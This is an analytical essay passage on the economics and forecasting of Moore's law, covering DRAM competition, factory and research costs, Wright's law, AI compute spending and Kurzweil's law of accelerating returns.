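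The next generation was the 64K chip. Most American manufacturers tried to get ahead by building it with new techniques they would need for the 256K chip that followed, and nearly all ran into unexpected problems. The Japanese firms instead enlarged and improved their 16K designs. They had 64K chips on the market at about the time the industry had expected them, almost two years before most of the Americans. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up only by redesigning their chips quickly and at great expense. By 1983 Japanese firms had three quarters of the world market for this kind of memory.

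A few years earlier, the American delays would probably have held up the whole generation, because few firms could have made the chip and their customers would have had to wait. Two years is a full doubling at Moore's 1975 rate. Foreign competition made a general delay less likely because engineers in different countries tried different approaches and didn't all get stuck on the same problem. It also made lateness more expensive, since the first firms to produce in volume had lower costs and could cut their prices before the others arrived. Firms could not safely run ahead of the curve either, since the Americans were late because they had attempted too much at once.

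Hardly anything in this story requires a belief in Moore's law. A firm that had never heard of it would still have lost its customers by arriving two years late. Expectation did play some part, because each company had to guess when its rivals would be ready, and the regular arrival of earlier generations was its best guide. But people in the industry didn't closely identify this pace with Moore's law until the mid-1980s, after Japanese firms had won the 64K market. This is also a single case, and nobody can know how long customers would have waited if the Japanese firms had failed too.

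### Doubling before anyone planned by it

Moore himself gave the best evidence against the self-fulfilling account. In a 2005 interview he said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". By 1975, component counts had been doubling roughly every year since 1959. The law did not yet have a widely known name, and Noyce's popular articles about the trend did not come out until 1977.

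Growth was about twice as fast in the years when nobody planned by the law as in the decades when everyone did. The early engineers had easy gains from better layouts that their successors lacked, so this doesn't mean that belief in the law slowed growth. But that belief can't have caused growth that happened before people held it. At most, the early growth depended on a vaguer confidence, such as Noyce's, that chips would get cheaper.

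Belief seems to have followed the facts after 1975 as well. Moore had said only that the new rate might be a doubling about every two years. The density of memory chips then doubled about every 26 months, and people called that Moore's law. Biggs calls a belief that reflects the facts instead of producing them an "inductively derived prophecy." People who hold such a belief can't easily tell it from one that produces the facts.

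The popular claim that transistor counts double every 18 months allows a rough test of whether belief set the pace. If it did, transistor counts on processors should have grown about a hundredfold per decade, but they grew roughly thirtyfold. Memory chips did come close to doubling every 18 months, but IEEE Spectrum attributes this to their being simpler to design. Engineers may have ignored the popular figure and planned by a better one, but then the expectation that mattered was their own estimate of what they could do.

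Tuomi denies that Moore's law drove the industry at all, and points instead to demand from outside it. When chipmakers ran out of customers, new demand came first from digital clocks and calculators, then from minicomputers and mainframes, then from the IBM PC with Microsoft's software, and in the mid-1990s from the web. Chipmakers didn't invent most of these uses and couldn't have scheduled them. New versions of operating systems and office programs also needed faster machines, which gave people a reason to replace computers that still worked.

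This is a good explanation of why the industry could keep selling its chips, but a less convincing reason to dismiss the role of expectation. One of Tuomi's grounds is that the law never described the industry accurately, but firms may still have moved faster because they were aiming at a target they missed. He also writes that the industry kept "falling forward", hoping that Moore's law would hold and rescue it economically, which describes firms acting on an expectation. His two claims fit together if confidence led firms to build and price ahead of demand, while inventions elsewhere determined whether doing so was profitable.

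### Plans that failed or slipped

If shared expectation were enough, the industry's shared plans should have worked out. Several important ones did not.

In his 1975 forecast, Moore counted on charge-coupled memories, which Intel soon dropped because background radiation disturbed their stored charge. He was as well informed as anyone and knew the company's product plans, but his confidence in the technology could not prevent this physical problem.

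Extreme-ultraviolet lithography was a much larger shared project. According to IEEE Spectrum, chipmakers expected to have it as early as 2004 and were still waiting in 2015. It reached volume production only around 2019. Transistor counts rose throughout the delay because manufacturers used their old machines to print fine layers in several exposures. The industry got the tool about fifteen years late and still stayed fairly close to the expected number of transistors. Firms were evidently committed to the pace rather than to one machine, since they paid for a clumsier method to keep it up.

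The attempt to move to larger wafers shows that a shared expectation can fail when one player's payoff is too low. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they aimed to start using 450-millimeter wafers in 2012, which have 2.25 times the area of the standard 300-millimeter wafer. This was a strong public signal, since the three companies were among the biggest buyers of chipmaking equipment. But the toolmakers would have had to redesign most of their machines for a handful of customers, who could then have bought fewer machines. The industry shelved the plan, and 300 millimeters is still the standard.

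Intel missed its own target for its "10 nm" generation, which it had planned for about 2016 but did not ship in volume until 2019. It had tried to raise density 2.7-fold in one step, which its managers later admitted was too aggressive. TSMC was already making its "7 nm" chips, of roughly similar density, in 2018. The episode resembles that of the 64K chip, in which a leading firm also attempted too much while a foreign rival kept up the pace.

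Expectations can also defeat themselves, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". In remarks that Tuomi quotes, Moore recalled that customers in 1983 predicted they would need three times as many chips as the industry thought it could make. Every manufacturer added capacity as fast as possible. Demand was about a third of what the customers had predicted, prices collapsed, and Intel shut about a dozen factories and laid off a third of its workers. It also left the memory business, although it had a leading one-megabit chip ready for production. The forecast was about sales, not component counts, which kept rising, but the episode shows that companies can all lose money when each invests because the others expect growth.

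### Pace, timing and the growth itself

Van Gerven reports that Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the design-software company Mentor Graphics, sees Moore's law as a by-product of the learning curve, and thinks the doubling didn't depend on people expecting it. Under the learning curve, also called Wright's law, the cost of a switch falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Rhines calls this "as near a law of nature as exists" in manufacturing. Van Gerven infers that aliens in a distant galaxy would also reduce their costs exponentially, though perhaps at a different pace.

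That last qualification matters because the learning curve relates cost to cumulative production, not to time. With the same invented figure of 20 percent per doubling, costs halve after 3.1 doublings. That takes about three years if cumulative production doubles every year, and about six if it doubles every two years. Expectation can help determine which pace we get. Firms that believe in the next generation of chips sell below cost, build factories early and order equipment before they need it, so production grows sooner than it would if they waited for proof of demand.

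Expectation probably explains much of why a new generation of chips and the machines and materials needed to make it tended to be ready in the same year. It also explains some of the pace, though nobody has measured how much, and fear of rivals explains at least part of what people attribute to expectation. Expectation does not explain why growth was possible, because the doubling began before people used it to plan, and plans failed when they were physically unworkable or unprofitable.

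Expectation also affects how the doubling might end. In the three-firm game, a firm invests if it is 70 percent sure that each of the others will, but not if it is only 60 percent sure. A fairly small loss of confidence could therefore stop a generation of chips that physics allows and customers would buy. A race would probably wind down more gradually, as one firm after another decided it could no longer afford to compete. Anyone who extends the curve to 2045 assumes that neither will happen.

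### Forecasts of artificial intelligence

Sarma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of their report, while the human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) They argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and make regulation seem urgent, and so may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They cite Moore's law and the 1994 roadmap as precedent, and note that a shared timeline could similarly help people coordinate safety research, infrastructure and regulation.

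The mechanism is plausible, but their case for it relies on the chip precedent and doesn't measure how much any forecast has changed investment. The precedent is also less similar than it looks. A chip roadmap gave each supplier a specification and a year, and anyone could later count the transistors. A forecast of general intelligence gives a year for something that experts define in different ways, so a supplier can't tell from it what to deliver. Such a forecast seems better suited to starting a race than to coordinating one. It could also prove suicidal in Merton's sense, if a warning that powerful AI is close led governments to slow it down.

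This argument is in tension with another part of the report. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal of where AI is heading, and they say the rating reflects each signal's consistency and independence. But if forecasts attract investment, then investment is partly a result of the forecasts and can't confirm them independently. The same goes for the growth in computing power that the money buys. Someone who predicts rapid progress, helps persuade investors to pay for more computers, and then cites the new computers as evidence is much like Merton's prophet. The prediction may still be right, as Moore's was.

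## What each doubling costs and who pays for it

Firms that expect the next doubling still have to pay for it. Moore's 1965 cost curve left out factory and research costs, which was a reasonable simplification when the best chips had about fifty components. Those costs have since grown so much that chipmakers can keep up the doubling only if their income also grows.

### Factory prices and Rock's law

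Rock's law is the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. It is named after Arthur Rock, the investor who raised the money to start Intel. *The real cost of sequencing* notes that it is also called "Moore's second law". The table compares the law with the prices of leading factories.

| Year | Price of a leading factory | Rock's law, starting from 2002 |
|---|---|---|
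| 2002 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2015 | $14 billion | $19 billion |
| 2025 | $22–28 billion | $108 billion |

Factory prices have risen a great deal, but much more slowly than Rock's law implies. The 2015 figure is for a Samsung plant in South Korea, and the 2025 range comes from TSMC's plans for Arizona. In 2024 TSMC planned three factories there for $65 billion. In March 2025 it raised the total to $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research center. Dividing each total by the number of factories gives $22 billion and $28 billion, though the second figure is too high because it includes the cost of the other buildings. So the price doubled about every six or seven years after 2002, and part of that was general inflation. The comparison is rough because factories differ in size and in what they make, but those differences are too small to explain the gap between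 $28 billion and the $108 billion implied by Rock's law.

Transistors can get cheaper even as factories get more expensive. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it rises about 2,900-fold between 2002 and 2025, while the price of a factory rises 11- to 14-fold. A factory that makes as many chips as before then costs less than 1/200 as much per transistor.

The size of the investment is the harder problem. Chipmakers usually write off their equipment over about five years, so a $25 billion factory costs $5 billion a year before staff, silicon or research. More than twenty companies made the most advanced chips around 2002, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do now.

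### Eighteen times the research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much more research it takes to keep chips doubling than it did in 1971. They define research productivity as

growth rate of the transistor count ÷ effective number of researchers.

They assume a steady growth rate of 35 percent a year, the continuously compounded rate of something that doubles every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they add up the research and development (R&D) spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, then divide the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. This gives the number of such people the money could have hired. Dividing by wages also makes some allowance for talent, since less able researchers usually earn less and so add less to the estimate.

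By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling about every two years. If researchers had stayed as productive as they were in 1971, the larger workforce would have doubled transistor counts every six weeks. There were about 21.5 doublings in those 43 years, so each one took about 14 percent more research than the one before (1.14^21.5 ≈ 18). This assumes that chips improved at a steady rate. If they slowed down, research productivity fell even more.

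The 18-fold figure depends on whose research counts.

| R&D that counts | Rise, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| All R&D of chip companies, plus the semiconductor share at conglomerates | 18-fold |
| Every company's R&D, in proportion to its semiconductor patents | 8-fold |
| The same, with conglomerates and newer specialist firms at half weight | 11-fold |
| Intel only | 347-fold |

The Intel figure mostly reflects the growth of one company, which was three years old in 1971 and did 0.4 percent of the industry's research. The 8-fold figure deserves more attention, because large chip companies now work on many things besides packing in transistors. Semiconductor patents fell from 75 percent of Intel's total in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. Adjusting for this may go too far, though, since patents on circuit design can fall into other classes, and better design also helps fit more transistors on a chip.

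Some of the extra research may also be duplication, which seems likely in an industry whose firms race each other. Bloom and colleagues check a version in which output grows with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, so doubling the researchers yields only 1.7 times as many ideas. The 18-fold loss of productivity would then shrink to about 9-fold.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed criticism in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Their first objection is that Bloom and colleagues simply define an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that it is no surprise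 that doubling density from 32 million to 64 million times its 1970 level takes 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did.

This is a fair objection to the paper's title, and Bloom and colleagues admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been more accurate. But it hardly weakens the finding about Moore's law, which is about percentage growth. A firm must still pay for the research behind the next doubling, however one counts the ideas.

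Guzey and colleagues also show how a few assumptions could make the whole increase disappear. They start from the 8-fold figure and halve it, supposing that semiconductor research has spread to other products such as solar cells and sensors. Then they suppose that the best engineers left for software, so that the average researcher has a quarter as many ideas, which lowers the factor to one. Finally, they suppose that getting anything done has become twice as hard in aging companies, which lowers it to one half. They don't believe this result and offer it only to show that the estimate is fragile.

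Only some of these assumptions bear on who has to pay. If research costs more because talented people went to Google, or because Intel became bureaucratic, the next doubling still costs more. The first two adjustments do lower the increase in cost, to perhaps 4-fold. In a reply printed with the criticism, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the number of constant-quality researchers working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 and 2005, and nobody in this debate seems to believe it.

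### Wright's law and Sahal's result

Research budgets and factories both have to come out of sales, and sales may in turn be what makes chips cheaper. That would follow from Wright's law, the learning curve that Walden Rhines sees behind the doubling. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of building airplanes. In symbols,

C = a × Q^(−w),

where C is the cost of one unit, Q is the number of units ever made, a is a constant, and w measures how quickly costs respond. If cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of Q, then 2^(−w) = 0.8, so w is 0.32.

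In 1979 Devendra Sahal noticed that Wright's law, which depends on output, can be impossible to tell apart from Moore's law, which depends only on time. Suppose cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, so that Q = Q₀ × e^(gt). Putting this into Wright's law gives

C = a × Q₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt).

Only the last factor changes over time, so cost falls exponentially at the rate w × g. Someone who plots cost against the date on a logarithmic chart will see a straight line and may conclude that time itself makes the product cheaper.

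For example, if w is 0.32 and output grows by 50 percent a year, the cost is multiplied each year by 1.5^(−0.32), or 0.88. It therefore falls by about 12 percent a year and halves in a little over five years.

Now suppose that annual output stops growing and stays level. At that point cumulative output is three times annual output, because 1 + 1/1.5 + 1/1.5² + … = 3. A year later it is four times annual output, then five times, so each year adds a smaller percentage to the total.

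| Years after output stops growing | Cost under Wright's law | Fall in the latest year | Cost if only time matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12% | 100 |
| 1 | 91 | 9% | 88 |
| 2 | 85 | 7% | 77 |
| 5 | 73 | 4% | 52 |
| 10 | 62 | 3% | 27 |

Under Wright's law, the next halving of cost takes almost 23 years. Exponential progress ends because the market has stopped expanding, even without any accident or physical limit. The accuracy of a cost curve extended to 2045 therefore depends heavily on which of the last two cost columns is closer to the truth.

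### Tests on dozens of technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the two laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment, computer hardware and beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Their version of Moore's law covers any technology whose cost falls by a fixed percentage a year. They also tested a rule in which cost depends on *annual* output, as it would if large factories were simply more efficient, and several combinations. They fitted each rule to each technology's data up to some year, forecast costs in later years, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

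Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and the time trend was nearly as good. Differences among technologies were about ten times as large as those among the rules. The annual-output rule was worse at short range, which suggests that accumulated experience has an effect beyond the scale of production. A rule combining time with experience fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

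Sahal's result explains the near tie. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so the two laws gave nearly the same forecasts. The database had too few products with a different pattern of growth to tell the laws apart.

Later tests came to much the same result. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the time trend as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock. On 53 technologies, the forecast errors were about as large as this model implied. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, did the same for Wright's law on 51 technologies and found it only slightly better than the time trend. Their test also gave Wright's law a large advantage by using the true figures for future output,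 which a real forecaster would have to guess.

Their estimates show how well Sahal's result holds. The table converts some of them into percentages and compares the directly measured w with the w calculated by dividing the rate of cost decline by the growth rate of cumulative output.

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative output | w, measured | w, from Sahal's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
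| Transistors | 39% | 79% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| DRAM | 36% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Solar panels | 11% | 37% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Beer | 4% | 16% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 43% | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Wind turbines fit worst, and their output grew unusually erratically. For most products, cumulative output grows much more smoothly than annual output, since one bad year hardly changes a total built up over decades. Cumulative output therefore tracks the passage of time even more closely.

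The transistor row also gives a rough idea of how the industry could afford its rising bills. If the number of transistors sold grows by 79 percent a year and the price of each falls by 39 percent, revenue is multiplied by 1.79 × 0.61, or about 1.09. By this estimate, sales grew by about 9 percent a year, while the research effort in Bloom and colleagues' baseline grew by about 7 percent, so sales could just about pay for the extra research. They could not have paid for a growing number of factories if the price of each had risen by 19 percent a year, as Rock's law requires, which may be partly why so many companies dropped out.

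All this depended on customers buying many more transistors whenever the price fell. If they had bought only 50 percent more each year, revenue would have fallen by about 8 percent a year, and the money for the next generation would have run out, however willing the engineers were.

It also raises a problem for Wright's law. Cheaper chips sell better, so falling costs raise output, and the two would be correlated even if manufacturers learned nothing from making chips. Separating cause from effect requires a product whose output rose and fell for reasons unrelated to its price.

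*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses data on several hundred American products from the Second World War, including ships, aircraft, vehicles and other munitions, whose output followed military need. Ford's production of the M-20 armored car, for example, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, but the hours of labor per car kept falling. Across the data, experience and the passage of time each accounted for about half of the fall in costs. Individual products varied widely, and an earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber had found that productivity stopped improving once production was scaled down.

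If Wright's law and the time trend are weighted equally, the stalled product in the earlier example would cost about 41 after ten years, compared with 62 under Wright's law and 27 under the time trend. I would be wary of applying this to chips.

For an armored car, the half of the progress that came with time includes gains that Ford got free from other industries, such as better steel and machine tools. For chips, much of that half would come from research funded by chip sales, so a stalled market would reduce that research too.

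### AI companies as the new customers

Chipmakers have long shared their costs with others. Tuomi observes that the microprocessor, a general-purpose chip that customers program, shifted much of the cost of designing complex systems to software developers. Buyers of personal computers, and later of phones, then paid for one generation of chips after another. AI is now the fastest-growing source of money.

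*Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models is growing 5-fold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Moore's law, at a doubling every two years, amounts to 1.4-fold a year.

Comparing growth in computing power with growth in electrical capacity shows roughly how much comes from better chips. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about 4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. More efficient hardware therefore contributed a factor of about 4 ÷ 3, or 1.33, a year. If that factor is typical, the 5-fold growth in training compute divides as follows, with the shares calculated from logarithms, as for Moore's 1975 factors.

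| Source of growth in training compute | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips | 1.33 | 18% |
| More chips, running for longer | 3.75 | 82% |

This measures efficiency per watt, but buyers care about computing per dollar. Spending figures also indicate that most of the growth in AI computing comes from larger budgets. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4-fold a year. Training compute is growing 5-fold, so cheaper computing contributes a factor of 1.25, or 14 percent of the growth. Even chips that doubled in performance every two years would account for only 22 percent.

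Some of that money never reaches a chip factory, because most spending on AI hardware goes to Nvidia, which designs chips and pays TSMC to make them. Nvidia's margin is relatively high, according to Epoch AI. Still, the orders are large enough to justify new factories, and they may eventually provide the test that Nagy and colleagues lacked. If output grows faster than before, Wright's law implies that costs should fall faster too, while a pure time trend implies that they should keep falling at the same rate.

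AI companies are paying for much of this with borrowed money. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank warns that these commitments could come under strain if expectations of future AI revenue fall.

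The Bank isn't predicting that this will happen, and it credits AI investment with supporting global growth. But it is concerned that lenders and investors have committed the money before anyone knows how much AI will earn.

### If expected profits fall

Existing factories would probably keep running, because their owners have already paid to build them and only need to sell chips for more than they cost to make. Future process nodes are more at risk, because most of the money for them hasn't been spent yet.

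Suppose a chipmaker expects a $25 billion factory to earn $7 billion a year for five years. (These earnings are invented.) At an interest rate of 8 percent, those earnings are worth $28 billion today, so the factory is worth building. If expected earnings fall by a fifth, they are worth $22 billion and the chipmaker should wait. An interest rate of 13 percent would have a similar effect, reducing the value of the original earnings to just under $25 billion. Disappointment about AI could lower expected earnings by reducing orders and also raise interest rates by making lenders more cautious.

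The industry can probably survive a bad year or two. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the internet boom ended. Intel's Pentium 4 still went from 42 million transistors in November 2000 to 125 million in a new version in February 2004, doubling every 25 months. Intel and its rivals kept investing because each expected demand to return and feared being late when it did.

But there were many more companies at the leading edge then, and each needed far less money. If one of today's three postpones a node, its rivals feel less pressure to hurry. Phone makers, who were often the first buyers of a new node before the AI boom, would still want better chips, though perhaps not as often or at the same price. A long slump would therefore be more likely to lengthen the time between nodes than to end their development.

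The research figures allow a guess at how much doublings would slow if chipmakers stopped increasing their research. Suppose they held it at a level just enough for a doubling in two years, and each later doubling took 14 percent more research than the last, the average increase from 1971 to 2014. The next doubling would take 2 years, and the following ones 2.3, 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4 years. Five doublings would take about 13 years instead of 10, and ten would take about 39 instead of 20. With the measure that shows research growing 8-fold, ten doublings would take about 32 years. An industry that stopped increasing its research in 2026 would therefore complete its tenth doubling between about 2058 and 2065, rather than in 2046.

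## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's argument for a singularity in 2045 allows for a slowdown in chips, even if their next ten doublings take until about 2060. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that Moore's law would end no later than 2019, and he told readers not to expect the growth of computing to end with it. He was describing a longer trend that began decades before the first chip.

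### The thesis and its five premises

The law has changed a good deal since Kurzweil first stated it. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), excerpted in the online index *Law of Accelerating Returns*, it reads: "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up." He meant that the time between important events keeps shrinking. He called the law "a basic attribute of the nature of time and chaos" and Moore's law a temporary method. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, defined order as "information that fits a purpose", such as survival for an animal or profit for a program that picks stocks.

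The 2001 essay adds a mechanism, in which each stage supplies the tools for the next, and traces it through the history of life. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Humans then began to make technology, which Kurzweil regards as a faster continuation of the same process.

*The Singularity is Nearer* (Kurzweil, 2024) reduces the law to the much narrower claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This is much easier to test than a claim about time and chaos.

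The whole argument comes down to five premises and a conclusion (the numbering is not Kurzweil's):

1. The price-performance of computing has grown exponentially for over a century, at a rising rate.
2. Each generation of tools helps to build the next.
3. When one paradigm runs out, pressure produces another.
4. The physical limits of computing are remote.
5. Enough computing, together with knowledge of how the brain works, will produce human-level AI by 2029.

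Conclusion: a singularity will come by 2045.

### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil supports the first premise with a chart of computing speed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. It plots 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers from five paradigms.

| Paradigm | Kurzweil's example |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | The machines that processed the 1890 US census |
| Relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes) | A British codebreaking machine of the Second World War |
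| Vacuum tubes (switches that control a current in an airless bulb) | The computer that predicted Eisenhower's election for CBS |
| Separate transistors | The computers used in the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer on which he dictated the essay |

Moore's law covers only the last row. Kurzweil prefers price-performance to transistor counts because it also captures design improvements, such as letting a processor work on several instructions at once. A speaker in STVP (2024), a Stanford lecture transcript, gives a simpler reason: "nobody buys transistors". The same speaker explains that the dots are the price-performance leaders of their day, and that lesser products would fill the space below them. Moore's charts similarly showed the most complex chips.

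Kurzweil told an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that he had expected a straight line on the logarithmic chart but got one that curved upward. As he reads it, price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by the end of the century. He fitted this curve to the data:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

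The table works out what the curve gives for several years, along with the doubling time at that point.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

The doubling times of three, two and one years are approximate. The curve gives an average of about 18 months from 1966 to 2000, so yearly doubling describes only the very end of the century. But the curve's upward bend greatly affects the forecast. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy about 5 × 10²⁰ calculations per second in 2045, about 1/5,000 of the number on the curve.

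### The equations

A supplement to the 2001 essay turns the second premise into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model has two equations:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

where a and b are constants. (Kurzweil writes the second as an integral. Taken literally, his version starts with no knowledge and so never produces any, but giving W a starting value W₀ repairs it.)

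Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

V = aW₀ × e^(abt),

and the doubling time is ln 2 / (ab).

The first equation assumes that twice the knowledge gives twice the computing power per dollar. The second assumes that a given amount of computing power adds the same amount of knowledge each year, however much people already know. Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects.

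The model produces steady exponential growth, however, only because Kurzweil made computing power exactly proportional to knowledge. If computing power rose with the square root of knowledge, it would increase by the same amount every year, and each doubling would take twice as long as the last. If it rose with the square of knowledge, it would become infinite at a definite date.

To explain the upward bend, he adds spending on computing, N, which itself grows exponentially at rate g:

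N = N₀ × e^(gt)

dW/dt = bNV

Knowledge now grows at the rate abN₀ × e^(gt) × W. Writing k for abN₀, the solution is

V = aW₀ × exp[(k/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)].

This is a double exponential because the growth rate at time t, k × e^(gt), itself grows exponentially. The model now also assumes that spending will keep rising by a fixed percentage a year, and that twice the spending makes progress twice as fast.

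Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip. It has the form (C^(pt))^(qt), which simplifies to C^(pqt²), so the growth rate would rise by the same amount every year instead of by the same percentage. The slip doesn't weaken his thesis, because his equations do lead to the double exponential he describes in words, and the curve he fitted to the machines has the correct form.

The model's mismatch with that curve is a more serious problem. The model assumes that the rate of progress rises in proportion to spending on computing. The rate on the curve rises 3.4-fold in a century, or 1.2 percent a year, so spending should have grown by only 1.2 percent a year too. But the price and output figures in the previous section imply that transistor sales alone grew by about 9 percent a year. Each extra dollar must therefore have sped up progress less than the one before, an effect that Bloom and colleagues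 found in chip research and that Kurzweil's model leaves out.

### From one paradigm to the next

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then very fast, and then leveling off as it nears its limits. But he argues that overall growth stays exponential because a new S-curve begins as the old one flattens.

Kurzweil's best example of one technology replacing another is the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. In the 1950s, engineers kept shrinking tubes to get more computing for the money, until they could not make them any smaller without losing the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors already had a strong market in portable radios, so the replacement was on sale before computer makers badly needed it. Kurzweil thinks this is what usually happens as a technology matures: "pressure builds for the next paradigm shift", companies fund alternatives,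 and one of them is already working in some niche when the old technology reaches its limit.

Kurzweil expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional computing, modeled on the brain. By his estimate, each connection between brain cells performs about 200 calculations per second, ten million times slower than the electronics of 2001. The brain makes up for this by packing its connections into a solid volume and using them all at once. His candidates for doing the same with machines included stacked silicon, light, DNA and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon atoms. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) went further and expected computing to reach the molecular and eventually the subatomic scale.

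The usual objection to such forecasts is that exponential growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits in a new habitat multiply until they run out of food and space. Kurzweil replies that evolution depends on two resources that hardly run out: its own growing order, which supplies better tools, and the "chaos" of its surroundings, which supplies new options. In technology, this chaos means human ingenuity and changing markets.

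Kurzweil concedes that matter and energy limit computing, but he calculated that computing would not approach that limit in this century. By his estimate, a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would have a million times the power of a human brain. This estimate supports the fourth premise, which concerns what physics permits. It does not support the third premise, which depends on whether anyone can manufacture such a device at a competitive price.

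### Human-level AI by 2029

To turn computing power into a forecast about intelligence, Kurzweil estimates the brain's capacity. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. For all of humanity, he multiplies this by ten billion people. He then uses his curve to predict when computers will reach each level.

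| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| All human brains | 2049 | 2059 |

An error in the brain estimate shifts these dates only modestly, for the same reason that an error in a physical limit does. The dates also depend on Kurzweil's decision to count, from 2000 onward, the kind of calculation that neural networks use. A neural network is a program, loosely modeled on the brain, that learns from examples by adjusting the strength of its connections. Kurzweil took this kind of calculation to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing, and he estimated that counting it makes the dates about six years earlier.

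In 2001 Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and proposed to get the software by copying the brain. Researchers would scan it, first by slicing frozen brains and later by imaging living ones from outside, then write mathematical models of each region. An essay reprinted in *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020) argues that the task is manageable because the genome is small. It holds about 800 million bytes, which he says compress to 23 million, less than a common word processor. The genome doesn't specify each connection, and the brain organizes itself through experience. He expected a complete map of the brain, with models of every region, within 30 years.

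The 2024 book relies much less on scanning and more on neural networks trained on large amounts of data. Researchers had mostly neglected these networks until the mid-2010s because computing was too expensive. Between 1969, when an influential book exposed the weaknesses of the simplest networks, and 2016, the computing power a dollar buys rose by a factor of 2.8 billion. On this account, cheaper hardware made an old idea work, and detailed knowledge of the brain was less necessary than Kurzweil had thought. The fifth premise therefore now depends less on neuroscience and more on price-performance.

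Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions of the test. He thinks a machine that passes will have to hide some of its abilities, since instant answers to difficult mathematical problems would reveal that it is a machine.

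### Why 2045

Kurzweil gets from human-level AI to a singularity by applying the second premise to intelligence. Machines can share what they learn with other machines at once, whereas a person who learns French cannot copy the skill to someone else. Machines can also work on improving their own designs. Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster. A year of their work would be like a millennium, and they would spend part of it making themselves even more intelligent.

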